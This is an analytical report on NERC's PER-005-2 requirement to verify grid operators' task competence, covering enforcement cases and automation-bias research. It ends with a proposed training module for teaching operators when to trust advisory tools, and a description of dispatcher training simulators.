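Under R3, companies must verify "at least once" that each System Operator and local control center operator can perform each assigned task. Companies have six months to do this after a task is added or modified.

The main clause covers people "assigned to perform" a task, but the six-month clause omits those words and covers each of the company's operators. Under a literal reading, a company that adds a task for the generation desk would also have to verify the staff of the transmission desk. The evidence NERC describes for the six-month clause concerns only "applicable personnel", so the clause probably covers only operators assigned to the task.

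NERC gives three examples of acceptable evidence:

- records showing that the operator can perform the task, with a name and date
- supervisors' check sheets with the operator's name, the date and the task completed
- results of learning assessments

Verification records don't have to show how long the operator took, whether a colleague helped or whether an advisory tool was running. A company with 40 operators and 80 tasks may need up to 3,200 checks. At 15 minutes each, they would take 800 hours, which makes a check sheet appealing.

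When FERC was considering PER-005-1, the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, argued that the standard would support reliability by measuring competence against a list of specific tasks, according to the Federal Register. R3 accepts a demanding assessment, which does measure competence, but it also accepts a check sheet that records one supervisor's opinion of one performance.

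Auditors are unlikely to notice if a company's check was too easy for anyone to fail. In its 2014 draft worksheet, NERC told them to pick a sample of operators and tasks and look for documents showing that the company had verified each person's capability at least once. For new tasks, they also check the dates. NERC did not tell them to judge how hard the check was.

### When three operators are missing

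NERC grades a violation of R3 by the share of operators whom the company has verified on all their assigned tasks.

| Share of operators verified | Severity level | In a company with 40 operators |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to under 100% | Moderate | 36 to 39 verified |
| 70% to under 90% | High | 28 to 35 verified |
| Under 70% | Severe | 27 or fewer verified |

If a company has verified 37 of its 40 operators (92.5%), the violation is Moderate. R3 has no Lower level. Missing the six-month deadline for a new or modified task is a High violation, however many operators were late.

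The bands can give odd results because they are based on the number of fully verified operators, not the number of completed checks. Suppose the three unverified operators have had no checks at all. The company has missed 3 × 80 = 240 checks, and its violation is Moderate. Another company has verified all 40 operators on 79 tasks but overlooked the eightieth, which was on its list from the start. It has missed only 40 checks, but its violation is Severe because none of its operators is fully verified. A control room with nine operators can't have a Moderate violation, because leaving one operator unverified puts it at 88.9%, below the Moderate band.

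The bands also give companies a reason to keep the check easy. A company that signs 40 forms without looking closely appears fully compliant. If it instead ran a difficult simulator exercise and three operators failed, it would know far more about its operators but would have verified only 92.5% of them. It could avoid a violation by taking those three off the task until they passed, but that would leave it short of staff.

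R3's High risk factor rates how much harm a violation could do, while the severity levels rate how far the company fell short. NERC reserves High for requirements whose violation could directly contribute to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures. PER-005-2 gives no reason for placing R3 in that group, and FERC approved the rating with the rest of the standard. The likely reason is that verification is the last check before someone who can't do a task takes charge of a control desk. A late review of the training program, by contrast, does no immediate harm if the operators are competent.

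The rating raises the penalty for skipping the check but does not make the check more demanding. R3 also depends entirely on the task list required by R1, which has only a Medium risk factor.

### Two enforcement cases

That dependence caused trouble for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs about 15,000 miles of transmission circuits in the Pacific Northwest. Its case is one of two involving the verification duty in *NERC Case Notes*, the law firm White & Case's summaries of enforcement actions. Both arose under PER-005-1, where the duty was numbered R2.

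In October 2013, auditors from the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), the regional enforcement body, compared Bonneville's task list with what its operators told them in interviews and found that the list left out "key and critical" tasks. WECC concluded that Bonneville could not have verified its operators on tasks it had never identified, so the faulty list put it in violation of both requirements. Bonneville had been giving competent training that went beyond the list, and WECC rated the risk as moderate. The violation lasted until June 2017.

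Bonneville paid no penalty, but that is probably weak evidence of how seriously WECC took the matter. In *Southwestern Power Admin., et al. v. FERC* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that NERC cannot fine federal bodies because Congress never clearly made them liable to pay. NERC (2020) cited that decision as its reason for imposing no penalty in a later Bonneville case under a different standard.

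The other case concerned Rochester Public Utilities, whose 161-kilovolt system mainly supplies one city. The utility had only 12 tasks on its list and could not show that it had trained operators on eight of them. It offered daily operator logs confirming that operators had performed those eight tasks. The Midwest Reliability Organization, which conducted the audit, rejected the logs as proof that anyone had trained the operators or verified their ability to perform the tasks correctly.

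White & Case report a $10,000 penalty for the training and verification violations together. The violations lasted from April 2013 to November 2017, so the penalty comes to about $6 a day. The auditors accepted the logs as some evidence of competence, and the operators had routinely done the work without a reportable event. The utility also had no IROL, and its system had little effect on the grid beyond its own area.

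Rochester's logs would be even weaker evidence in a control room with a redispatch tool. An entry recording that an operator brought a line back to 400 megawatts doesn't show whether the operator found the 160 megawatts of redispatch or clicked "accept". By the auditors' reasoning, doing the job every day is not enough, because someone has to assess the performance. A supervisor's check sheet meets that test, but only barely if the supervisor saw nothing except the click.

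No prominent enforcement case has arisen under R3 of PER-005-2 itself, although NERC's lists of minor violations may include minor ones. The two older cases both concerned missing tasks or records. Neither shows what would happen to a company whose records were complete but whose checks were too easy.

### A check with no expiry date

The verification duty took effect in April 2013. An operator who passed that month, and whose tasks have not changed since, may still be relying on a check more than 13 years old. The standard requires verification "at least once", and a single check cannot detect skills the operator loses afterward. Companies should also keep the check sheet, because although the standard's evidence-retention rule eventually lets them discard it, they might then struggle to prove that the check took place.

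NERC's rationale for R3 describes the requirement as an opportunity to create "a baseline from which to assess training needs". NERC did not design R3 to track skill over time, and a baseline is of little use without a second measurement to compare with it.

Defenders of R3 can reply that the second assessment comes from R1, because a systematic approach includes refresher training and, as NERC told FERC, determines each operator's level of competence. A company with a sound program would therefore reassess its operators during refresher courses, whether or not R3 required it. This is a good answer for companies that already take training seriously, but R1 sets no interval for reassessment, and other companies can run refresher courses that record only attendance.

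The yearly program evaluation may also reveal that operators are losing skill, but it is much better at identifying weak courses than weak operators. Suppose all 40 operators score 90 on an annual exercise, and a year later three of them score 40 while the rest still score 90. The average falls only to 86.25, which looks like ordinary variation. A company would spot those three immediately from individual scores, but the program evaluation doesn't have to include individual scores.

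NERC's *PER-003-2* also requires the three main kinds of organisation to staff their real-time desks with operators who have shown minimum competence in areas such as transmission operations by earning a NERC certificate and keeping it valid. This duty is continuous, unlike the one in R3, but the certificate covers general competence and not a company's own tasks. A certified operator may know how power divides between parallel lines but never have seen the local redispatch tool fail. PER-003-2 does not cover Transmission Owners, so the R3 check may be the only one these two standards require for some local control center operators.

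The six-month allowance also lets operators use a new procedure before the utility has verified that they can. Suppose a utility introduces a new overload procedure, and its 40 operators each handle four serious overloads a year. Together they will handle about 80 in the first six months. If the utility verifies operators at a steady pace, those it has not yet verified will handle about 40 of them.

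There is a case for allowing some delay in verification. Operators work rotating shifts, so requiring everyone to pass before anyone may use a new procedure could hold up an improvement for months. But a company can easily set its own stricter rule, for example by letting operators use a new tool only once they have passed and keeping the old procedure for the others.

### What each kind of assessment can observe

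The nuclear industry uses a more exacting format, called a job performance measure, to check a single task. Under a checklist published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, each measure should identify where the test takes place, the starting conditions, the cue to begin, the critical steps and the standard for success. An instructor or other expert reviews that standard.

For the overloaded line, the starting conditions might be a flow of 440 megawatts, a meter stuck at 380 and an alarm assistant that repeats the false reading. The cue is the loss of the parallel line. Confirming the flow from other readings is a critical step, so an operator who skips it fails even if the line ends up within its limit. An operator therefore can't pass by relying on the assistant alone.

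The choice of method still limits what an assessor can learn.

| Method | What the assessor can observe | What the assessor can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check sheet for work on shift | How the operator handles real equipment, colleagues and pressure | Rare emergencies, and what the operator does when the tool is wrong |
| Oral examination | Whether the operator understands the task and can explain each decision | Whether the operator would notice a problem unprompted, and how quickly |
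| Simulator assessment | What the operator notices, does and leaves undone, and when | Behaviour that differs when operators know someone is testing them |

A check sheet is good evidence that an operator can do everyday tasks such as approving an outage request, but poor evidence that the operator can catch bad advice. Suppose a redispatch tool gives a bad recommendation in one overload out of eight, and an operator misses 30% of the bad recommendations. A supervisor who watches one real overload has a 1/8 × 0.3 = 3.75% chance of seeing that operator accept bad advice, and about 96% of the time will see nothing wrong and sign the sheet.

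An oral examination can cover a dozen kinds of failure in an hour, including some that would be hard to simulate. It can also expose an operator who has memorised a procedure without understanding it. But an examiner who asks "What would you do if this meter had frozen?" has already given the operator a reason to suspect the meter. Suspecting it unprompted is the hardest part of the job, so an operator who answers perfectly may still trust the same reading on a night shift.

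Only a simulator, or something close to it, lets the assessor create a failure and watch how the operator responds. The simulator rule in R4 covers emergency training but not verification, so a company may own a good simulator and still verify all its operators with check sheets.

### Testing whether operators catch bad advice

To test whether an operator can spot bad advice, an assessor has to plant mistakes, called seeded errors, in the recommendations the operator sees. Airport software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and the screener learns straight afterwards that the picture was false. A control room can't safely do this on a live grid, because an operator who believed a false recommendation might overload a real line before anyone could tell them it was a test.

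A test with one seeded error is not enough to verify an operator's capability, because an operator who misses 30% of errors still has a 70% chance of passing. If the test has five errors and the operator must catch them all, that chance falls to about 17% (0.7⁵). But a pass mark this strict also fails some good operators. Someone who misses only 5% of errors would have about a 23% chance of failing.

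| Test | Chance of passing for an operator who misses 30% | Chance of passing for an operator who misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 error, must catch it | 70% | 95% |
| 5 errors, must catch all | 17% | 77% |
| 10 errors, must catch all | 3% | 60% |
| 10 errors, may miss one | 15% | 91% |

The last of the four tests best distinguishes these two operators. It passes slightly fewer weak operators and many more good ones than the five-error test.

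These figures assume that the trials are independent, meaning that catching or missing one error doesn't change the chance of catching the next. This is often false. An operator may catch or miss all five frozen meters in a test depending on whether they know about that fault, so testing five versions of it reveals little more than testing one. The errors should therefore differ in kind, for example a stuck reading, a breaker that doesn't exist, a plant on the wrong side of the bottleneck and a battery that will run out in an hour.

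Operators who know that the next exercise contains an error will check everything, and the test will measure how well they search after a warning. The company can fairly tell them that errors will appear during the year's training without saying when. Even then, the first error they catch may put them on guard, so the company would do better to spread the errors over several sessions.

Most of the recommendations in the test should be sound, because if nearly all are wrong, operators will soon learn that they can pass by refusing every one. At the error rate of one in eight from the example above, a test with five errors needs 40 recommendations. At five minutes each, that takes three hours and 20 minutes per operator, or about 133 hours for a staff of 40. The company could save time by having operators carry out the full redispatch for a few recommendations and simply accept or reject the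 rest.

The assessor must then score both missed errors and rejections of good recommendations. Suppose one operator catches four of the five errors and rejects two of the 35 good recommendations. Another catches all five errors but rejects 20 of the good recommendations. A test that counts only missed errors ranks the second operator higher, although that operator made 20 wrong decisions and the first made three.

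One mistake is more serious than the other, so the total alone doesn't show who did better. Accepting a bad recommendation could cause the utility to lose the line. Rejecting a good one usually means a delay of a few minutes while the operator works out another plan, though even that may be too long with only 14 minutes to spare. A company has to decide how many needless rejections it will tolerate to avoid one bad acceptance, and set the pass mark accordingly before the test. It should also avoid counting a quick check of the meters as a rejection, since that is the habit it wants to teach.

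A company could adopt such a test without waiting for NERC, because learning assessments already count as evidence under R3. Using the test in its first round of verification would give the company an actual baseline to compare with scores from the next round.

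## Whether training teaches operators when to trust a tool

Training on an advisory tool should teach operators to accept its good advice and reject its bad advice. In experiments, people who had watched a tool fail were much better at catching the next failure of that kind than people who had only heard that it might fail. But the benefit doesn't seem to extend to other kinds of failure, and the experiments lasted hours, while an operator may use a tool for years.

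### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Suppose a redispatch tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A trusting operator accepts all 1,000. A careful operator rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. A suspicious operator can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones and rejects 60% of each.

| Operator | Bad advice accepted | Good advice rejected | Total errors |
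|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Careful | 20 | About 48 | About 68 |
| Suspicious | 20 | 570 | 590 |

The trusting operator makes the fewest errors, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of calibrated reliance. The careful operator accepts 30 fewer bad recommendations but rejects 47.5 good ones on average. This reduces total harm if accepting a bad recommendation does more than about 1.6 times (47.5 ÷ 30) as much harm as rejecting a good one, which is usually true on an overloaded line.

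A lesson full of frightening examples could reduce the acceptance of bad advice simply by making operators reject more advice of every kind. An operator who is suspicious of all advice catches as much bad advice as a careful one, so to find out whether training worked, a company needs to measure how often operators accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice, both before and after the training.

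Operators can also make mistakes when the tool reports nothing. Psychologists call it an omission error when an operator misses an overload because an alarm assistant didn't report it, and a commission error when an operator follows a wrong recommendation. Both are forms of automation bias. Complacency, the failure to check the tool, can go unnoticed for years because an operator who never checks makes no mistakes as long as the tool is right.

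### How checking turns into habitual approval

Checking a good tool is tedious. If 5% of its recommendations are wrong and each check takes two minutes, an operator finds an average of one error for every 40 minutes of checking. An operator who checks 20 recommendations in a row has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.95²⁰).

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, expect each correct recommendation to raise the user's trust and so reduce the effort the user puts into checking. Since the tool is usually right, nothing bad follows, and the user checks still less. They expect a failure to have a stronger effect in the opposite direction, lowering trust and increasing checking.

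In the first experiment, 56 engineering students in Berlin ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Most had an aid that diagnosed faults. Students had to click on a reading to see it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had looked at. The students checked more than 90% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis. Over time they skipped only readings that were useful but not essential, which looks like efficient checking.

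When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error but accepted the diagnosis anyway. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than before.

A second experiment, with 88 students, helped explain this. The researchers stopped the simulation just after each student had decided on a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who followed the bad advice, five had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not report them correctly, a failure Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing". Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower.

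A rule that operators must check two meters before accepting advice may achieve little, because an operator could see 440 megawatts on the second meter and carry on as if it read 380. The computer would still record that they had followed the procedure.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, affects experts as well as novices, and does not go away with simple practice. During a storm, phone calls and alarms compete with the assistant's answer for an operator's attention.

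The evidence is weaker that every correct recommendation makes people less careful. If it did, they should follow more bad advice after a long run of good advice. Among students in the second experiment who had not yet seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, but only three of 22 did so after 20. The longest sessions included only two hours of work with the aid. People may take months to start approving recommendations out of habit, or some may be much more prone to it than others.

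### Telling people that a tool can fail

The simplest training is a warning. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes experiments showing that a warning can do little. Eighty students performed a simplified flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Those students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

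The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though a glance at the gauges or map would have shown the mistake. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

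As a group, these students underrated the aid. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They still followed most of its bad instructions, though those who thought it less reliable made fewer errors. A utility therefore can't rely on a trust survey to find out whether its operators trust a tool too much.

Skitka then tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also had to verify the instructions, and learned about omission errors, commission errors and how to avoid them.

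| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Explaining the two errors to students led them to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions than the basic training did, but it did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member who shared responsibility for monitoring.

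The basic training resembles a single slide warning operators that the assistant can make mistakes. Students who received it followed 64% of the wrong instructions. A better explanation reduced this to 43%, a real improvement, but at that rate operators would still follow a lot of bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review goes further and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since the better explanation reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

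The result for pairs matters in control rooms, where companies often count on a colleague to notice an operator's mistake. In the experiment, the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with a separate job may be a weaker safeguard than companies expect.

### Letting people see the failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used the same life-support simulation to test whether seeing a failure works better than hearing about one. Twenty-four students practised finding faults by hand, then trained with an aid that was supposed to detect and diagnose them. The instructors warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the instructors made sure those students noticed. The researchers analysed the results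 of 23 students.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with two of the 11 (18.2%) who had seen the aid miss faults in training.

When the aid missed another fault three faults later, the groups were almost equal, at 22.2% and 18.2%. The warned students had learned about as much from a single real failure as the others had from training. In a control room, operators would learn this from a missed overload on a live grid.

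In the final test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. About 74% of the students followed it, and those who had seen the aid miss faults did no better than the rest. They had learned to keep watch when the aid reported no fault, but not to question its diagnoses.

An earlier study by the same research group, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, found the reverse. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. The researchers see an advantage in this, because someone with well-calibrated trust should not stop trusting a whole tool when one part of it fails. But it also means more work for trainers, and the researchers recommend that training include failures of every function.

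It probably also means that an operator who has practised with frozen meters will be no better at noticing a switching instruction for a breaker that doesn't exist. This is an inference, since neither experiment used grid tools or language models, but it casts some doubt on whether a few general checks will protect operators from new kinds of error introduced by the next software update.

### How long the lesson lasts

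The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues came closest to testing this. Half of the 88 students saw the aid make a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the error, no earlier failure | Followed the error, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
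| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Seeing the aid fail early cut the share of students who followed its later bad advice from about 20% to 4.5%. Students who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly for the whole session, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking even then.

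Most of the benefit comes from the row of students who had only five correct diagnoses in between. After 20, the comparison is three students against two, which is too close to show that the lesson was still working. With numbers this small, chance could also explain the difference between the rows, so the experiment does not prove that the lesson fades.

A theory of memory gives a reason to expect the effect of training to fade. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) treats trust in a tool as something people learn from stored experiences. In its model, a memory's strength is the logarithm of a sum, plus random noise. Each past encounter adds t⁻ᵈ to the sum, where t is the time since the encounter and d sets how quickly memories fade.

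Suppose d is 0.5 and time is in days. A failure that an operator saw a week ago adds 0.38, while one shown in a class 180 days ago adds only 0.07. If the tool has given sound advice every day since that class, that advice adds about 25, so the operator's recent, frequent experience of the tool working far outweighs the failure shown in class.

Lebiere and colleagues developed the model from an experiment in which people searched aerial images with an aid that was right 70% of the time, so the grid figures here are only an illustration. But they suggest that a utility would get more from short exercises spread over the year than from one long class when it introduces the tool.

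### Professionals make both errors

Professionals do somewhat better than students, who have no career at stake and no years of practice to fall back on. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

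| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong in more than half of those cases. NERC hopes that artificial intelligence will let less experienced operators take on senior work. If grid operators resemble radiologists, the less experienced operators who benefit most from the tool will also be the most likely to follow its bad advice.

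*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a study of breast-imaging decisions, supports the same conclusion. Among 20 residents, those with more medical training had 0.09 times the odds of automation bias of the less advanced group, though the exact figure may not hold up with so few participants. Their training was in general radiology, which lets a doctor form an independent opinion to compare with the machine's output, and a lesson on how AI fails cannot replace it.

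Pilots made the same mistake in a simulator study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe. The study tested two kinds of aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Both improved the pilots' decisions when the information was correct, but made them worse than having no aid when it was wrong. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response than with the one that only identified where the ice was.

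Professionals also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written cases, and some of the physicians could use a large language model. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

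The same thing happened in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a test of whether finding faults in an AI system teaches people to rely on it appropriately. The system was right 80% of the time, while participants, who could see its advice, averaged 64%, so they would have done better by accepting all of it. They believed that the system got less than 60% of tasks right and that they could outperform it with its help.

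Medical AI has improved much since 2024, which makes this second error, rejecting good advice, more serious. If a tool is wrong 50 times in 1,000, an operator who rejects 5% of its good advice makes about 48 needless rejections. If a new version is wrong only five times, the same habit still produces about 50 needless rejections but can prevent at most five mistakes. Operators need to update their checking habits as tools improve, and a class that covers only tool failures won't help them do that.

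### What grid operators have shown so far

Grid researchers have studied trust more than calibrated reliance. One of the best recent studies, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Dutch grid company TenneT and the EU-funded project AI4REALNET. It examines GridOptions, a tool that suggests ways to relieve congestion up to 24 hours ahead. The study took place in the control room with all eight senior operators who used the tool.

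The operators scored 90 out of 100 for completing a set of tasks with the tool and 69 for trust in AI tools. Three of them also did some freer tasks, rated the tool about 92 for usability, and reported almost no workload. These are good results for the screen design, but they don't show whether the operators would catch a bad suggestion, because the researchers did not include any. Viebahn and colleagues propose testing bad suggestions next, along with tests under higher workload or stress.

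AI4REALNET has since built some of what such a test needs. A project report from CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, describes 12 scenarios, 62 performance indicators, simulated failures and cyberattacks, and protocols for measuring trust and workload. A grid company could use a simulated failure to corrupt the tool's advice and then count how many operators follow it.

An earlier American trial found too little trust in the tool. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022), Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues gave a prototype recommender to one experienced power engineer in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. He solved the same problems with and without it. He often ignored its recommendations, and the tool made no significant difference to his performance.

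The participant had reasons for rejecting the tool. It identified equipment by number, while operators know substations by name, and some of its recommendations did not match normal operating practice. He also felt he hadn't used it enough to judge its reliability. A longer paper on the trial, *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), uses the word "disuse" for failures that occur when people reject what a tool can do. But rejecting an early prototype may well be good judgment, and one participant is too few to decide the question.

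Tianzhixi Yin, a PNNL researcher, said in an article by PNNL (2023) that many operators "simply don't trust" machine learning. If so, a utility that installs its first redispatch tool may initially need to teach operators when the tool is right. The danger of operators accepting bad advice would grow later, after the tool had usually been right for a year or two.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of air traffic controllers and instructors in the United Kingdom, found that they learn at work where a tool is dependable and where it isn't, rather than making a single judgment about whether it is trustworthy. They keep revising this view through their own and their colleagues' experience. This fits the Berlin finding that people judge each function of a tool separately. It also suggests that a utility can, at little expense, discuss the tool's latest mistakes at shift handovers, so that 40 operators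 learn from a failure that only one of them saw.

It is unclear how much of the laboratory evidence applies to grid operators. They have advantages that the students lacked. They know their system well, their procedures require them to test actions, and contingency analysis will expose many bad plans even when the operator misses them. But the students could rely on correct information elsewhere on the screen, whereas an operator's meters can also be wrong. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

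The biggest difference is the time scale, since Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their sessions had to compress into hours what normally takes months or years. It seems safe to expect that operators will sometimes follow bad advice, that experience will reduce the problem without ending it, and that seeing a failure will teach them more than hearing about one. The percentages should not go into a utility's risk assessment, because nobody knows how they would change after years of shift work.

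### Explanations, confidence scores and committing first

Some alternatives to training change what the screen shows, so they don't depend on what operators remember. Explanations are the most popular, but the evidence for them is disappointing. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they don't consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. The same could happen on the grid if a tool relying on a frozen meter gave a clear, logical explanation of why a line at 380 megawatts needs no action.

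An explanation is more useful if it gives the operator something specific to check. In the image-search experiment behind their model, Lebiere and colleagues displayed the age of the aid's data and the number of sensors that supplied it. A control room could display similar details, such as "Flow 380 MW, one meter, unchanged for 11 minutes", which would be more useful to an operator than a paragraph of reasoning.

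Displaying a tool's confidence can direct operators to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Suppose the redispatch tool marks 100 of its 1,000 recommendations as doubtful, and 40 of the 50 wrong ones are among them. An operator who checks only those, at two minutes each, finds an error every five minutes on average. Checking all 1,000 would find one only every 40 minutes and would be much harder to keep up.

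Ten wrong recommendations would remain among the 900 that the tool marked as reliable, and the operator would have little reason to look at them. Confidence scores also miss some of the worst cases, because a model that receives a plausible but false reading, such as one from a frozen meter, may report as much confidence as usual. Lebiere and colleagues warn that an attacker could also damage a tool's performance without changing the cues on the screen.

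Another remedy is to give less specific advice. In the study of icing, pilots suffered less from wrong information when the aid described the problem and left the response to them. GridOptions instead presents several options with evidence for and against each, so the operator has to choose among them rather than just accept or reject one. Viebahn and colleagues expect this to reduce both kinds of error. It may, but if all the options rest on the same false reading, comparing them won't show that the reading is wrong.

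Finally, the software could withhold its recommendation until the operator has committed to a view. The reasoning is strong, because people who look at the meters without taking in the readings are superficially checking an answer they already have, and an operator who has no answer yet must read the meters to produce one. But neither the Berlin nor the NASA experiments tested this, so its value in a control room is still an inference.

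The commitment can be much shorter than a full plan. In about a minute, the operator could enter the flow on the line from an independent reading and choose which side of the bottleneck needs more generation. That would catch both the frozen meter and the plant on the wrong side. However, experts may become attached to their first answer and reject better advice, as the physicians seem to have done.

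Operators still need training with any of these remedies, because they have to learn what a confidence score covers and why they must enter a flow before the screen shows a plan.

### A training module the evidence would support

The module below is for a utility whose tool detects overloads, diagnoses their causes and recommends redispatch. It takes five hours of initial training and one hour every six months. It would supplement the topics NERC recommends, and is meant for operators who already know how to relieve an overload without the tool, because they need that knowledge to judge its advice.

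| Part | What operators do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 30 minutes | Accept or reject a mixture of good and bad advice before any lesson | Inference |
| The two errors, 30 minutes | Learn how people come to accept bad advice, miss what a tool doesn't flag, and reject good advice | Experiment with students, for accepting bad advice only |
| Sorting past outputs, 1 hour | Separate the tool's correct and incorrect outputs and describe what each group has in common | Current practice; benefit is an inference |
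| Live failures, 3 hours | Work through 30 events, with two failures each of detection, diagnosis and recommendation | Experiments with students for detection and diagnosis; inference for recommendation |
| Refresher, 1 hour every six months | Meet failures again, including new kinds | Inference |

The sorting exercise comes from PNNL, whose simulated control room is called the EIOC. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes an AI literacy course in which operators compare examples that a model classified correctly with those it got wrong. The exercise is appealing because it teaches operators where a particular tool fails. They might discover, for example, that most of its bad redispatch plans come from days when a third line was out for maintenance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised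 study of physicians, cites work suggesting that AI literacy training may increase the benefit of such tools, though medical consultations differ considerably from control-room work.

The number of live failures follows Bahner and colleagues, who used two misses among ten faults in an hour of training. At the same rate, three functions give six failures in 30 events. The instructor should tell operators afterwards that the tool failed far more often in class than it will at work. An operator who leaves believing that the tool is wrong one time in five, when the real figure is one in 20, has learned to reject good advice.

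During the live failures, the instructor should sometimes pause the exercise just after the operator accepts or rejects a recommendation and ask what the meters showed. Research in Berlin used this method to find that people can look at information without taking it in. That the method would also help in training is an inference, but asking takes little effort, and a record of mouse clicks can't replace the operator's answer.

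Fallon plans to use such records to compare the displays an operator opens with an ideal sequence. The score is the number of correct steps divided by the total of correct, unnecessary and missing steps. An operator who opens five of the six right displays and one unnecessary one scores 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. This method detects skipped checks well, but an operator who opened only the six right displays and took in none of them would still score 100%.

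The six-month interval is a guess, because no experiment here ran long enough to support a specific figure. The utility should set the interval from its own results. If operators catch 80% of bad recommendations just after the module and 50% six months later, the refresher should come sooner.

The utility can measure the module's effect by repeating the baseline test with new examples, some containing seeded errors. Suppose operators accepted 50% of bad advice before the module and 20% afterwards, while their rejections of good advice rose from 5% to 25%. Over 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, the module would prevent 15 bad acceptances and cause 190 needless rejections. That is worthwhile only if a bad acceptance does at least about 13 times as much harm as a needless rejection. If it doesn't, the next class should include more cases in which the tool was right and the operator's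 first instinct was wrong.

The utility should also test operators on one kind of failure that the class didn't cover. If they catch a battery that will run out in an hour as often as they catch the frozen meters they practised on, the training has taught them a skill that extends beyond the practised failures. The Berlin results suggest that they won't, in which case the utility will have to keep adding failures to the module as it discovers them.

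## Training simulators and emergency exercises

A dispatcher training simulator joins a simulated power system to a copy of the control room's screens. A utility can use one to freeze a meter and see whether its operators notice, which it can't safely do on the live grid. PER-005-2 requires some companies to use this kind of technology in emergency training, but it doesn't require them to include the advisory tools their operators rely on. If a tool is included, it may make different mistakes in the simulator than in the control room.

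### How a simulator works

A simulator is built around a mathematical model of the power system that calculates flows, voltages and frequency. The results go to a copy of the energy management system (EMS), so the trainee sees the same displays and alarms as on shift and can run the same contingency analysis. From a separate station, an instructor trips lines, freezes meter readings and changes demand. The instructor usually also plays the staff of power plants and neighboring control centers over the phone.

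Suppose the trainee asks two plants to begin the 160-megawatt redispatch for our overloaded line. Every second or so, the model moves each plant's output slightly toward its new level, recalculates the flows and voltages, and sends them to the EMS copy as if they were readings from the field. After four minutes, the plants have shifted 40 megawatts, and the flow on the line has fallen from 440 to 430. The trainee reads the new figure and chooses the next action, which changes the model again.

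The model updates voltage in the same loop. If the trainee connects a capacitor, a device that raises voltage, the model recalculates the voltage at nearby substations. Some customers' equipment then draws more power, which slightly changes the flows.

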